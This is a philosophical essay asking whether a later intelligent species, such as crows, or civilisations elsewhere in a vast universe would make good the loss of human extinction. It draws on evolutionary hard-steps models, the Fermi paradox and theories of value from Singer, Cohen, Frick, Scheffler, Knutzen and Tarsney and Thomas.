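In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) doubt that something must be improbable because it seems to have happened only once. Other cases may have vanished without trace. Plants and algae can use sunlight because, over a billion years ago, one of their ancestors took in a bacterium that could, and many biologists treated this as a unique event. They then realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same with a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has only three known species, and if it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would almost certainly not know about it.

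Another explanation is that the first species to fill a niche keeps others out of it. Humans may have done this to the Neanderthals, though researchers disagree about why the Neanderthals died out. Living things can also destroy the conditions that made them possible. Life probably began when the air had no oxygen, and later organisms added it, so life could not easily begin again today.

Mills and colleagues also offer a different explanation for why humans evolved so late. People can live permanently only where there is at least half as much oxygen as in today's air at sea level, and open fires need nearly 90% as much. The air has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of the Earth's history. On this account, humans could not have evolved earlier, so Carter's coincidence can be explained without hard steps. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted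 his model, but they suggest a way to test it against theirs. If there are no hard steps, telescopes should find many Earth-like planets whose air shows signs of life.

If humans have been keeping other species from becoming intelligent, our extinction would remove the obstacle. But this could explain the absence of rivals only during the few hundred thousand years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. For most of the 400 million years before our species appeared, there were animals on land and enough oxygen to light a fire, and as far as we know none of them lit one. Mills and colleagues note that we might be unable to recognise the traces of an industrial civilisation that old, but that is not a reason to think there was one.

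Even so, their account allows much more optimism than Carter's. If an intelligent species takes an average of 400 million years to appear after there is enough oxygen, the chance of another appearing in the next 500 million years is about 70%, compared with less than 10% if one hard step remains. But the 400-million-year figure comes from our own case, so the selection effect applies to it too.

### Convergence

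Unrelated lineages sometimes evolve similar traits independently, which biologists call convergent evolution, but they disagree about how far it extends. Eyes evolved separately perhaps 40 times. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris points to crows that use tools, dolphins that solve problems and octopuses that escape from their tanks, and infers that self-conscious intelligence was a likely outcome of evolution. Stephen Jay Gould, also a palaeontologist, thought that if the history of life were replayed from the beginning, the chance of anything like human intelligence evolving would be vanishingly small.

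Similarly, *An astronomer calculated that Earth's intelligent life is probably 'rare'* reports a study finding that if we reran Earth's history, life would probably start again quickly, but intelligence would not evolve often. After human extinction, however, history would continue from where it is now, so someone can agree with Gould about the replay and still expect a clever species of ape or crow to evolve greater intelligence.

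The biologist Ernst Mayr gave a reason for pessimism about intelligence returning. He estimated that there have been some 50 billion species on Earth and observed that only one developed humanlike intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that there may be many routes to intelligence, so it could be likely overall even if each route is very unlikely. This is possible, but the more routes there are, the stranger it is that no other species has developed such intelligence.

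The same difficulty arises for Conway Morris's examples. The common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was probably a tiny worm, so problem-solving has evolved more than once. Mills and colleagues go further, quoting a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other animals. But if the components of intelligence are so common and only one species has ever combined them into a civilisation, combining them may be the hard part. Convergent evolution is good evidence that clever animals would return even after a large disaster, but much weaker evidence that any of them would write or build cities.

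Big Think calls it an "overwhelmingly safe bet" that intelligence would evolve again within 500 million years. Ord was far less confident in the interview itself, where he compared the possibility to a safety net and called it "a much smaller chance than people imagine". The philosopher William MacAskill also concludes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that we should not count on a successor. This seems right, given how little anyone knows about the last step. Estimates of 10% and 70% are both defensible, and both are far from the certainty that Diderot and Hartmann assumed.

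### Civilisations elsewhere

The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, and even slow spacecraft could cross it in about 100 million years. The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked in 1950 why, then, no aliens are here. People often call this the Fermi paradox. It seems puzzling mainly because there are so many stars that even a small chance of a civilisation around each should produce many.

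Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using single best guesses for quantities about which we know almost nothing. In their simplified example, a star has a civilisation only if nine conditions hold, and the probability of each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the average of 0.1 for each, the chance per star is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations and would almost never be empty. But some of the nine probabilities may be very close to zero, and only a few need to be for civilisations to be very rare. If we allow for the whole range, the chance that the galaxy is empty is more than one in five, even though the average number of civilisations is still 100.

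Using more realistic ranges, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the probability that we are alone in the galaxy between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe between 39% and 85%. The higher figures depend on treating the absence of any sign of others as strong evidence that we are alone. The strength of this evidence is controversial, since radio searches have covered only a tiny part of the places and frequencies where a signal might be.

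*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Robin Hanson and colleagues, 2021) tries to explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. Some stars last for trillions of years. If their planets are habitable and intelligent life requires several hard steps, nearly all civilisations should appear long after now, because the chance of completing those steps rises steeply with time. The paper suggests that we are early because new civilisations can appear only until "loud" ones, which expand across space and visibly change it, fill the universe. In the authors' model, loud civilisations already control 40–50% of space, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

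This explanation is speculative and may be unnecessary. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude, more simply, that planets around the longest-lived stars are probably not habitable. If they aren't, and if there were only two or three hard steps, as the newer estimates of the Earth's future suggest, then it is much less surprising that we appeared when we did.

A civilisation that would exist whether or not we went extinct does not replace ours. It offsets some of the loss only if it does something that we would otherwise have done. Hanson's loud civilisations might do this by settling galaxies that our descendants would have settled. A quiet civilisation that never leaves its own planet would replace nothing, though its existence might still affect how we should judge the size of our loss.

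The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is also hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence evolves easily. If Mills and colleagues are right that there are no hard steps, civilisations should be common on older planets. Perhaps they exist but we have not looked carefully enough, or they do not want to spread. They may also usually destroy themselves, in which case a successor to humanity would probably do so too. Hanson had earlier used the term "Great Filter" for whatever prevents dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. The easier it was to reach our current stage, the more of that filter may lie ahead of us and any successor.

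### Tonn's comparison

Tonn (2007), in *Futures sustainability*, compared three probabilities: that humanity will avoid extinction for good, that new intelligent life would evolve if we died out, and that this new species would avoid extinction. He held that extinction would be preferable only if the product of the last two exceeded the first, and he thought the first was greater.

His comparison becomes a formula if we add the value of what each species would achieve. Let *a* be the chance that a successor appears, *b* its chance of lasting success, *w* the worth of its future relative to ours, and *p* humanity's own chance of success if it escapes the present danger. (The earlier formula for the expected loss used *p* for the chance of a successor.) If a successful human future is worth 1, humanity's prospects are worth *p* and a successor's are worth *a* × *b* × *w*. The share of the loss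 that a successor would make good is therefore

*a* × *b* × *w* / *p*.

Nobody knows the right numbers, so those in the table are only illustrations.

| Case | *a* | *b* | *w* | *p* | Share made good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| One step left, only just hard | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 10% |
| No hard steps | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Successor likely to destroy itself | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4% |
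| Successor's future worth half of ours | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Humanity likely to fail anyway | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 100% |

In the last case nothing is lost through extinction, but only because a successor is five times as likely to succeed as we are. Unless we have a reason to expect that, we should set *b* equal to *p*. Someone who is pessimistic about humanity because technology is dangerous has to be equally pessimistic about the next species to invent it. When *b* equals *p*, the two cancel out and the share is *a* × *w*.

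There may even be reason to set *b* lower than *p*. Human extinction would be evidence that technological species tend to destroy themselves if our own weapons caused it, but not if an asteroid did. A successor might also have less time and fewer easily mined metals, although it might learn something from our ruins. The value of *w* depends on what we think makes a future good, so we can't determine it from biology alone.

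Tonn's comparison also omits a possibility raised in the earlier example of waiting, that a successor could still appear if humanity survived now and failed later. If the successor's prospects would be just as good then, survival is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*x*, where *x* = *a* × *b* × *w*. With the numbers in the first row, this is 0.55 instead of 0.5, and the share made good drops from 20% to about 18%.

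Extinction now is then better than survival only if *x* is greater than 1, however poor humanity's own chances are. A later failure might leave a successor with worse prospects, for instance if it also ruined the biosphere. If it left no chance of a successor, Tonn's original test would apply again.

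## Whether a successor would make good the loss

Suppose humanity ends gently, as described earlier, because everyone freely decides not to have children. Fifty million years later, the descendants of crows build a civilisation. It has as many members as humanity would have had, their lives are just as good, and none of them would have existed if humanity had survived. This case assumes the return premise, however doubtful, and leaves out the violence that usually makes extinction terrible. Any remaining loss must come from the delay or from the crows not being us.

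### Counting only welfare

Someone who judges outcomes by total welfare will say that nothing is lost, or only time.

1. The value of an outcome depends only on how much welfare it contains, not on who has it.
2. The successor's lives contain as much welfare as the human lives they replace.

Therefore the outcome with the successor is as good as the one in which humanity survives.

The philosopher Peter Singer made this kind of reasoning familiar in *Practical Ethics* (1979), where he applied it to farm animals. If a farmer painlessly kills a contented hen and raises another that would not otherwise have lived, total welfare stays the same. Singer accepted that animals with no awareness of their own future might be replaceable. He denied that persons are replaceable, because killing them frustrates their plans and their wish to go on living.

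Singer's exception gives humanity little protection here, because nobody in the case kills anyone. The successor replaces people who would have been born later, who have never had plans or wishes. Oddly, this makes everyone who would have been born over the next million years easier to replace than any one person alive today.

The delay could make the second premise false. If complex life on Earth has between 500 million and a billion years left, and humanity would have lasted to the end, a civilisation that starts fifty million years late misses 5 to 10% of that time. If neither civilisation would last more than a million years, the delay causes no loss.

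Some people would also give later welfare less weight just because it is later. Even if its weight fell by only one part in a million each year, welfare in fifty million years would have about 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup> of the weight it has today, and the successor would replace almost nothing. But the same discount would make Parfit's billion years worth only about a million years at today's weight, so it doesn't help anyone who thinks the length of humanity's future makes extinction uniquely bad.

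The first premise is harder to defend, because adding up welfare leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. The philosopher Owen Clifton makes a similar point about extinction in a paper that Queen's University announced. He notes that a dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia. By that measure, a large enough population of oppressed crows could more than make up for the loss of a just and flourishing humanity. Anyone who finds this absurd must think that something besides total welfare matters, and a successor might lack it.

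### Whether it matters when humanity ends

Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears, whether or not anything follows it. Humanity is bound to end at some time, and whenever it does, a last generation will see its hopes cut short. Handfield quotes Lenman as saying that "from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference" when this happens. If Lenman is right, the only loss for the crows to make up for is the last generation's disappointment, but they come far too late to do that.

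The argument seems to prove too much, since everyone dies eventually and it still matters whether a person dies at 20 or at 90. Lenman can reply, as before, that people who are never born are not deprived of anything, but anyone who counts total welfare will say that the world is worse without them.

Handfield has a reply that avoids this dispute. If humanity lasts longer, the people who would have been its last generation benefit, because others carry on their projects. The new last generation has its projects cut short, but its members can't complain about the postponement, because without it they would never have existed. So there are always people with a reason to postpone extinction, and nobody has a complaint of this kind against postponing it.

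As Handfield admits, this reasoning does not take suffering into account. Even a wretched last generation could not say that postponing extinction had made it worse off, so we need some other consideration to decide when to stop. Lenman also thinks the wish for people to come after us can give way when we expect their lives to go badly.

### Keeping what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought we should not always accept an equally good substitute for something valuable. Mogensen quotes him as describing a bias "in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something better could take its place. If a city demolishes a fine old theatre to build a slightly finer one, the city becomes more beautiful, but its people have still lost something. The same argument can be applied to human extinction.

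1. We have reason to keep a valuable thing that exists, even if something as good or better would replace it.
2. Humanity is a valuable thing that exists.
3. A civilisation of crows is not humanity.

Therefore we have a reason to keep humanity in existence, and the arrival of the crows would not remove it.

Mogensen notes that today's tropical rainforests arose as a result of the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. The biologist Chris Thomas observes that diversity has risen again after every mass extinction, and asks whether we are about to see another great burst of new life. Mogensen thinks this is little comfort to anyone who wants to keep the species we have. A person can be glad that the rainforests exist, and even that the asteroid hit, and still oppose felling them for the sake of whatever might grow there in fifty million years.

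Cohen's view does not obviously protect unborn generations. Everyone alive today will die whether or not humanity survives, so having children does not preserve any of them. According to Mogensen, Cohen wanted us to conserve future valuable things in the same way as present ones. But conserving something that will exist is different from bringing it into existence, and the people who would have been born after the extinction never exist. To oppose a gentle extinction, a follower of Cohen has to say that we should conserve humanity as a whole, which, like a choir, lasts only if it gains new members.

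Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. If the right response to something with final value includes trying to sustain it, we have a reason to prevent even a painless extinction. This would explain why many people want humanity to continue for a very long time but see no need to fill the Earth with as many people as it can support.

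One difficulty is that the crows have these capacities too. If they can reason, love and act justly, their civilisation has final value on the same grounds as ours. But we sometimes value a particular thing, and not just the qualities that make it valuable. I may love a friend for her wit and courage, but I would not accept an equally witty and courageous stranger in her place. If tigers died out and another large striped cat evolved, conservationists might be delighted with it, but they would not say that the tiger had survived. Similarly, the crows' civilisation would add something of great value to the world, but it would not restore humanity.

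This reply fails if final value belongs to reason itself, wherever it occurs. Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity explains why extinction is bad. If it does, the crows make good the whole loss except for the fifty million years in which nobody was reasoning. Fichte's narrator did not mind who advanced reason, and so should be fairly content with the crows as successors.

Others doubt whether humanity deserves to be preserved. Cohen did not think we should conserve unjust social arrangements, even if they are valuable in some respect. In 1989 the philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that, after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Mogensen adds that we destroy other things worth conserving. Over the past 500 years, extinction rates among mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been at least as high as those behind the five great mass extinctions.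 However, a child born next year will have had no part in this. Our record is a better reason to change how we live than to stop having children, though it makes it harder to say that humanity is valuable on the whole.

Frick's view faces a further problem if it is combined with the claim that adding happy people is neutral. On Broome's account of neutrality, a populated future and an empty one cannot be ranked precisely, and Mogensen points out that this imprecision can prevent good features, as well as bad ones, from making one future better than the other. The two may remain unranked even when the final value of humanity is added to the populated future. So Frick may be right that gentle extinction would involve a real loss, but unable to conclude that the world would be worse overall.

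### Work for others to carry on

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how you would feel if you knew that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after your peaceful death. He expects that many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would no longer seem worthwhile. He also considers the world of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone has become infertile. Nobody there dies early, but he expects that people would still lose heart.

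1. Much of what we do is worthwhile only if other people will carry it on or benefit from it after we die.
2. If humanity ended soon, there would be no such people.

Therefore the approach of extinction would take away much of the value of our own lives.

The crows would do little to restore this value. A doctor close to curing a human cancer would have no patients, and someone who teaches Welsh to children would have no pupils. Knutzen (2023) observes in *Unfinished Business* that Scheffler is mainly concerned with preserving what people already care about, and that each generation might therefore be satisfied if culture never changed again. Even a splendid civilisation would preserve almost nothing people now care about if it began fifty million years after the last Welsh speaker died.

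Scheffler's argument is limited because the harm would fall mainly on the last few generations, who are a tiny group compared with the 10<sup>16</sup> people in Bostrom's estimate. Handfield notes, for example, that if people gave up philosophy shortly after his death, this would threaten his own projects much more than Plato's. Some of Scheffler's comments suggest that our projects need an endless line of descendants, but Handfield thinks a long, finite period is enough. He must be right if anything people do has value, since humanity cannot last for ever.

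Jonathan Bennett wanted humanity to continue for a different reason. He wrote in 1978 that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because the story had been exciting and included long endeavours that were unfinished. He did not think the happiness of possible people gave us a reason to create them, and he regarded his wish for humanity to continue as a personal preference. Knutzen develops this preference into something closer to an argument.

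1. Humanity has begun shared endeavours with valuable goals that it has not reached.
2. It is good for such endeavours to reach their goals, or at least to get closer.
3. Extinction would stop them.

Therefore extinction would be bad in at least one way, even if nobody's happiness counted.

Knutzen distinguishes the value of continuing something from the value of finishing it. Art has no definite goal, and Picasso is supposed to have said after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature. Knutzen also argues that reaching this goal would have value beyond its effect on welfare. It would seem more meaningful for future people to find out how common intelligent life is than never to know, even if the knowledge made nobody better off.

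Knutzen compares such endeavours to a relay race that lasts many lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the eventual victory. If our runner collapses and another team starts from the beginning fifty million years later, that team may finish the race, but ours will not. How much this matters depends on why we care about the endeavour. Knutzen thinks it would be strangely narcissistic to care mostly about our own contribution, since we can find the discoveries important in themselves. If we care mostly about the discoveries, the crows' physics should console us a great deal. But Knutzen also places the value in endeavours that are already under way, and the crows would be starting their own.

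The philosopher Thomas Hurka discusses a principle that gives a similar result. On this principle, the first instance of an achievement is the most valuable, and repetitions are worth less and less until they are worth nothing. The crows would then get little credit for rediscovering Pythagoras' theorem, but full credit for everything humans never discovered. So there would be no permanent loss as long as they got further than we did and made the discoveries we would have gone on to make.

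Knutzen raises perhaps the most serious worry about finishing things for their own sake. If people stood in a long chain and lit lamps to form a beautiful pattern that nobody would ever see, and none of them benefited, their effort would be pointless. A finished science that did nothing for anyone might be pointless too. Knutzen replies that science, unlike the lamps, aims at something valuable and gives meaning to the lives of those who take part. This is a good answer, but it would apply equally if the scientists were crows.

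### Wrongs to people who exist

Someone can agree that a successor would make the world as good as before and still object to causing extinction. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020), Finneron-Burns applies contractualism to extinction. This is the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two.

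1. An act is wrong only if it gives someone a reasonable objection on their own behalf.
2. People who never exist have no such objection, and the loss of civilisation is not in itself an objection on anyone's behalf.
3. Causing extinction can give existing people such an objection, by killing, hurting or traumatising them.

Therefore any wrong in causing extinction lies in what it does to people who exist.

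No successor could cancel a wrong of this kind, because compensation has to reach the person who was wronged. If an arsonist burns down my house, it doesn't help me that strangers will later build a better one on the same spot. The happiness of the crows is even less use to someone who died in a nuclear war fifty million years earlier. On this argument, the extermination that Sade recommended would be wrong whatever nature might create afterwards.

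But Finneron-Burns's argument gives us no reason to regret the gentle extinction in our example. By that argument, extinction is not wrong if nobody suffers as a result, with or without the crows. This is the main reason to doubt that extinction matters only because it wrongs existing people.

In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) object that contractualism doesn't rule out claims by people who might never exist. They draw on a late paper by Parfit, who argued that coming into existence can be good for a person even though it isn't better for them than never existing. They add that a claim to exist need not be as strong as an existing person's claim to a benefit.

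If they are right, the people who would have been born after the extinction may have a claim that the happiness of other creatures does not satisfy. But the crows must have the same kind of claim, since they will never exist if humanity survives. In the fifty-million-year case, there are just as many crows and their lives are just as good, so the two groups' claims seem to balance, unless belonging to our species makes a claim stronger.

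### What a successor could inherit

The discussion so far assumes that the crows start from nothing. The loss would be smaller if they could inherit some of what humans made, but little of it would last for fifty million years. Paper rots and hard disks fail within decades or centuries, and most of the land surface would wear away or end up under new rock. The records on the two Voyager probes may stay legible for much longer, but the probes are leaving the solar system. Anyone who wanted to leave the crows a library would have to plan it carefully and perhaps put it on the Moon, where rain would not erode it.

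The crows would also have to understand it. Archaeologists still cannot read Linear A, though the people who wrote it on Crete less than 4,000 years ago had the same kind of brain and much the same needs as we do. Mathematics and diagrams of atoms might be easier, because the crows would already know what they referred to. Unfortunately, this is also the knowledge they could most easily have discovered without us.

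Art is different because nobody would write *King Lear* a second time if the text were lost, even if crows learned to write well. If the text survived and crows could read it, they still might not understand why an old man cares so much about his daughters' flattery. They might find something in it that we never noticed, and so inherit the play in a sense, though not in the way Shakespeare's admirers would hope.

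Promises and debts cannot pass to a successor. If I promise my dying father to look after his garden and then neglect it, a stranger who later restores it has not kept my promise. According to Knutzen, some philosophers think that we owe it to past generations to make their sacrifices worthwhile. The crows would owe those generations nothing, though if they learned something useful from our medical records, they might make some of the sacrifices behind those records worthwhile. They also could not apologise for slavery or pay compensation for it. Knutzen replies that past injustice gives us reasons to make amends while we are here, but no reason to keep the species going. This seems right, since people would not have children just to make amends.

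### Better or worse values

The case stipulates that the crows' lives are as good as ours, but not how the crows treat others. A civilisation can be very good for its members but terrible for the animals it farms. To know whether the crows would make up for the loss, we also need to know what they would value.

Charles Darwin thought that a creature's way of life would shape its conscience. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he supposed that if people lived like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. The crows would need to cooperate to build a civilisation, so they would probably have some idea of fairness and of keeping promises. But they might apply it only to their own flock. Humans have often done the same, and most of us still exclude other species.

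Mogensen describes a view on which we should care about the quality of the values that govern the future, whether or not they resemble ours. He grants that our present values are no doubt badly mistaken. Even so, they might be the best foundation we have, because the alternatives are to leave the future to indifferent nature or to the values of some unknown species, and neither inspires much confidence.

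One could object that this is favouritism, since our own values will usually come out best by our standards, and the crows could say the same about theirs. If there are moral truths that any intelligent creature can discover, the crows may be as likely to discover them as we are. They might do better, for example if they evolved from animals that were less violent towards strangers than our ancestors were.

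But we do know something about how humans correct their mistakes. People abolished slavery partly because its opponents could appeal to principles that many slaveholders already claimed to accept. Our descendants may have values that would shock us, but Mogensen suggests we could still welcome the result if each change happened for the right reasons. The crows may have an equally good history of correcting their mistakes, but we have no evidence of it. This makes us less certain what their values would be, though it doesn't show that they would be worse on average. Their civilisation could be much kinder than ours or much crueller.

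### How much comes back

The table assumes that the crows' values are no worse than ours and that they inherit nothing from us.

| What matters | What the crows restore | What remains lost |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | All of it, or nearly all | At most about a tenth, through the delay |
| The fate of the last generation, whenever it comes (Lenman) | Nothing | The last generation's hopes |
| Keeping existing valuable things (Cohen), or humanity for its own sake (Frick) | A valuable civilisation | Humanity |
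| The projects of people alive at the time (Scheffler) | Almost nothing | Much of the value of the last generations' work |
| Unfinished endeavours (Bennett, Knutzen) | Most of the knowledge | The completion of our own endeavours |
| Not wronging existing people (Finneron-Burns) | Nothing | Any wrong done to them |

Most people care about more than one of these things. Suppose someone thinks that welfare makes up 80% of the value of humanity's future, the continuation of humanity itself 10%, and its unfinished endeavours another 10%. If the crows restore all of the welfare, none of the continuation and half of the endeavours, they make good 85% of the loss. For someone who divides the value 30%, 50% and 20%, they make good only 40%. If there is a 40% chance that a successor appears at all, the expected loss is 66% of the value of humanity's future for the first person (1 − 0.4 × 0.85) and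 84% for the second (1 − 0.4 × 0.4).

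## Whether the size of the universe makes the loss negligible

Someone who accepts that a successor may never come, or would replace only part of what was lost, can still appeal to the scale premise. This premise can refer to two separate ideas that people easily confuse. The first is that the universe may be indifferent to us. The second is that it may contain so many other lives that losing ours would hardly change the total, or infinitely many, in which case the total would not change at all.

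### Importance to the universe

Hume, in *Of Suicide*, wrote that a human life is "of no greater importance to the universe than that of an oyster". He was answering people who thought human life too important for people to dispose of. He compared his own death to walking out of a room. The change would be important to him but not to the universe, because the matter in his body would go on playing its part there. He added that even if human life were very important, nature has left it to our judgement, since we decide about it every time we dodge a falling stone.

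This is weaker than the scale premise. After arguing that nobody can disturb the order of the universe, Hume asks separately whether suicide harms society. He would not have needed to ask if importance to the universe determined what people may do. In his last footnote he says that we have no authority over other people's lives, although their lives are presumably no more important to the universe than his own.

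It is also unclear what it would mean for something to matter to the universe. If it means changing the laws of nature, then nothing matters to the universe, not even the destruction of a galaxy. The same is true if it means that the universe cares, because the universe has no mind. *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter* appeals to the universe's perspective, but ends by suggesting that without us there would be no perspective from which to compare a universe with human understanding and one without it. If so, nobody can appeal to the universe's perspective to show that extinction doesn't matter.

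Thomas Nagel gave the standard reply to arguments from size in his 1971 essay *The Absurd*. He argued that our small size and short lives, which people often cite as reasons for calling life absurd, can't be what makes it absurd. If a life of seventy years is absurd, one that lasted forever might be infinitely absurd. And if we grew, or the universe shrank, until we filled it, our lives would be no less absurd. The same reasoning applies to extinction. If the universe consisted only of the solar system, the end of humanity would still remove the same people, friendships and discoveries.

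People also say that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel replied that, by the same reasoning, nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. David Velleman objects in *Life Absurd?* that some facts about the distant future are also facts about the present. He would be thrilled to learn that people would still read his essay in a million years, because it would already be true of his words that they will last that long. This is a good objection to Nagel, but it doesn't support indifference to extinction, because if it matters now whether our work will last, we have a reason to want there to be future readers.

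Nagel thought that if nothing matters from the standpoint of eternity, "then that does not matter either". He recommended irony instead of despair, but he did not claim that humanity is important. Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, takes a similar view of size: if some things are valuable in themselves, a large universe doesn't make them less valuable.

### What else there is to care about

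Kahane agrees that the universe's size cannot reduce our value, but thinks it is reasonable to worry about our significance, which is different. Something is significant if it deserves attention, and this depends on what else there is to attend to. If you witness a terrible accident, you shouldn't be thinking about a stain on your suit. The stain is as bad as it was before but has become insignificant.

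For Kahane, the cosmic standpoint is the impartial standpoint that takes everything into consideration. Someone who considers everything knows about us too, so he thinks the common picture of it as a view from very far away, where we would be too small to see, is mistaken. One person crying out in pain might be harder to hear in a vast empty hall than in a closet, but the pain matters just as much. It would deserve a smaller share of our attention only if the hall were full of other people in pain.

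As far as we know, the hall is nearly empty. An exploding gas giant with no life on it is no competition for us. Kahane therefore argues that if we are alone, our significance is immense:

1. We have value.
2. If there is no life elsewhere, nothing else in the universe has value.

Therefore, if there is no life elsewhere, we are the only thing that matters, even from the cosmic standpoint.

He adds that rarity may make us more valuable, as it does an antique statue when few others like it survive.

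The first premise covers all sentient life on Earth, much of which could outlive us. To show that human extinction in particular would be cosmically significant, Kahane also needs the claim that human intelligence gives our lives a special value. He thinks nearly everyone accepts some version of it.

The second premise is false if mountains and canyons are valuable even when nobody sees them. There are probably trillions of fine canyons on other planets, and together they might outweigh us. Kahane finds this absurd. If God had to choose between a universe of magnificent canyons with nobody to see them and a universe with dull scenery and sentient life, he should clearly create the one with sentient life. Kahane concludes that either canyons have value only for those who contemplate them, or no number of canyons could outweigh beings who think and feel.

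If there are many other civilisations, however, Kahane says that our significance is "massively diluted" and our extinction matters less. The scale premise therefore depends on whether intelligent life exists elsewhere, although Sade appealed only to the stars, because other minds compete with us for attention and stars do not. The cosmic standpoint makes our loss look small only if the return premise is true in its "exists elsewhere" form, and the evidence for that is poor.

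Humanity also keeps a good deal of significance if we are uncertain whether other civilisations exist. Suppose we measure that significance by humanity's share of all the value in the universe, ignoring other animals, and think there is a 40% chance that we are alone. Even if our share would be practically zero in a crowded universe, our expected share is still about 40%.

Even if humanity is only a tiny part of what is valuable in the universe, this matters less than it seems to. We can't attend to everything valuable, but that gives us a reason to neglect one thing only if we could do something about another. If a doctor has one patient in a remote village, crowded hospitals on other continents that she will never reach don't justify neglecting him. Similarly, we can do nothing for civilisations in distant galaxies, so they give us no reason to take less care of our own.

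### Adding, averaging and diminishing value

Total utilitarians add up everyone's welfare, so on their view the loss of a good human future is equally large whatever else exists. Some other theories of value make distant populations relevant even if we can't affect them. Average utilitarians judge a world by the average welfare of everyone in it. Variable-value theories, which Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983, are a compromise between these views, and count extra lives for less as the population grows. For example, ten people might count for almost ten times as much as one, while doubling a population of a million would add almost nothing.

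In a crowded universe, averaging seems to favour the scale premise. Suppose there are already a million lives with a welfare of 5 each. Adding a thousand lives at 8 raises the average to

(5,000,000 + 8,000) / 1,001,000 ≈ 5.003,

an increase of about 0.003. Adding a thousand lives at 4 instead lowers the average by about 0.001. If there were a trillion other lives, both changes would be about a million times smaller. It is tempting to conclude that an average utilitarian in a large universe shouldn't care whether humanity survives.

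But the other lives also reduce the effect of everything else we could do. Suppose we can either add a thousand people at 8 or raise a thousand existing people from 5 to 7. If those thousand are the only people in the universe, raising their welfare increases the average by 2 and adding new people increases it by only 1.5, so an average utilitarian should help the existing people. If they belong to a population of a million that also averages 5, helping them increases the average by 0.002 and adding new people increases it by about 0.003. Both effects are now tiny, but adding people has the larger one, so the average utilitarian should add them.

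The algebra explains why. If *N* people have an average welfare of *a*, and we add *m* people with a welfare of *w*, the average changes by

*m*(*w* − *a*) / (*N* + *m*).

When *N* is much larger than *m*, the denominator is practically *N* whatever we do. The ranking of our options then depends on *m*(*w* − *a*), the sum of the amounts by which each new person's welfare exceeds the existing average. Adding twice as many people therefore does twice as much good, as it does for total utilitarians, whereas in a small population it does less than twice as much.

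Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a general version of this result. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others, and it is additive if the value of a world is the sum of separate contributions from each life. They show that if the background population is large enough, average utilitarianism ranks options the same way as critical-level utilitarianism, an additive theory on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above a certain level, here the average welfare of the background population. Variable-value theories approach the same result. Some egalitarian theories, which penalise inequality, approach an additive theory that gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off.

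Not every theory works this way. One exception gives each person less weight than the person just below them in welfare, so the best-off people in a large population hardly count. Suppose a huge number of people already have a welfare of 100. On this theory, it can be better to add two people at 99 than one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the last person's higher welfare counts for almost nothing. Tarsney and Thomas consider some of this theory's implications crazy.

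### How many lives are in the background

The result matters in practice only if the background population is large. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that about 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> mammals have lived in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs went extinct, assuming that 10<sup>11</sup> were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year. A similar estimate for all vertebrates over the last 500 million years is 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>. By comparison, Bostrom's estimate of future human lives rises to 10<sup>17</sup> if ten billion people are alive at a time instead of one billion.

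Mice may count for less than people. Tarsney and Thomas calculate that if each mammal counts for a fiftieth of a person, the mammals still amount to about 10<sup>16</sup> people. If we weight them by lifespan and number of neurons in the cortex, the figure falls to about 10<sup>13</sup>, still a thousand times the number of people alive today.

The background may also include aliens. The whole universe seems to be at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach, so if civilisations are scattered evenly, at least 99% of them are beyond our influence.

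Many people will feel that dead mammals have nothing to do with whether humanity should survive. An average utilitarian could respect this feeling by counting only lives in the part of the universe that our choices can affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that we should want to make the whole world better, not just the part that lies in our future, and they give an example in which this restriction makes people work against each other.

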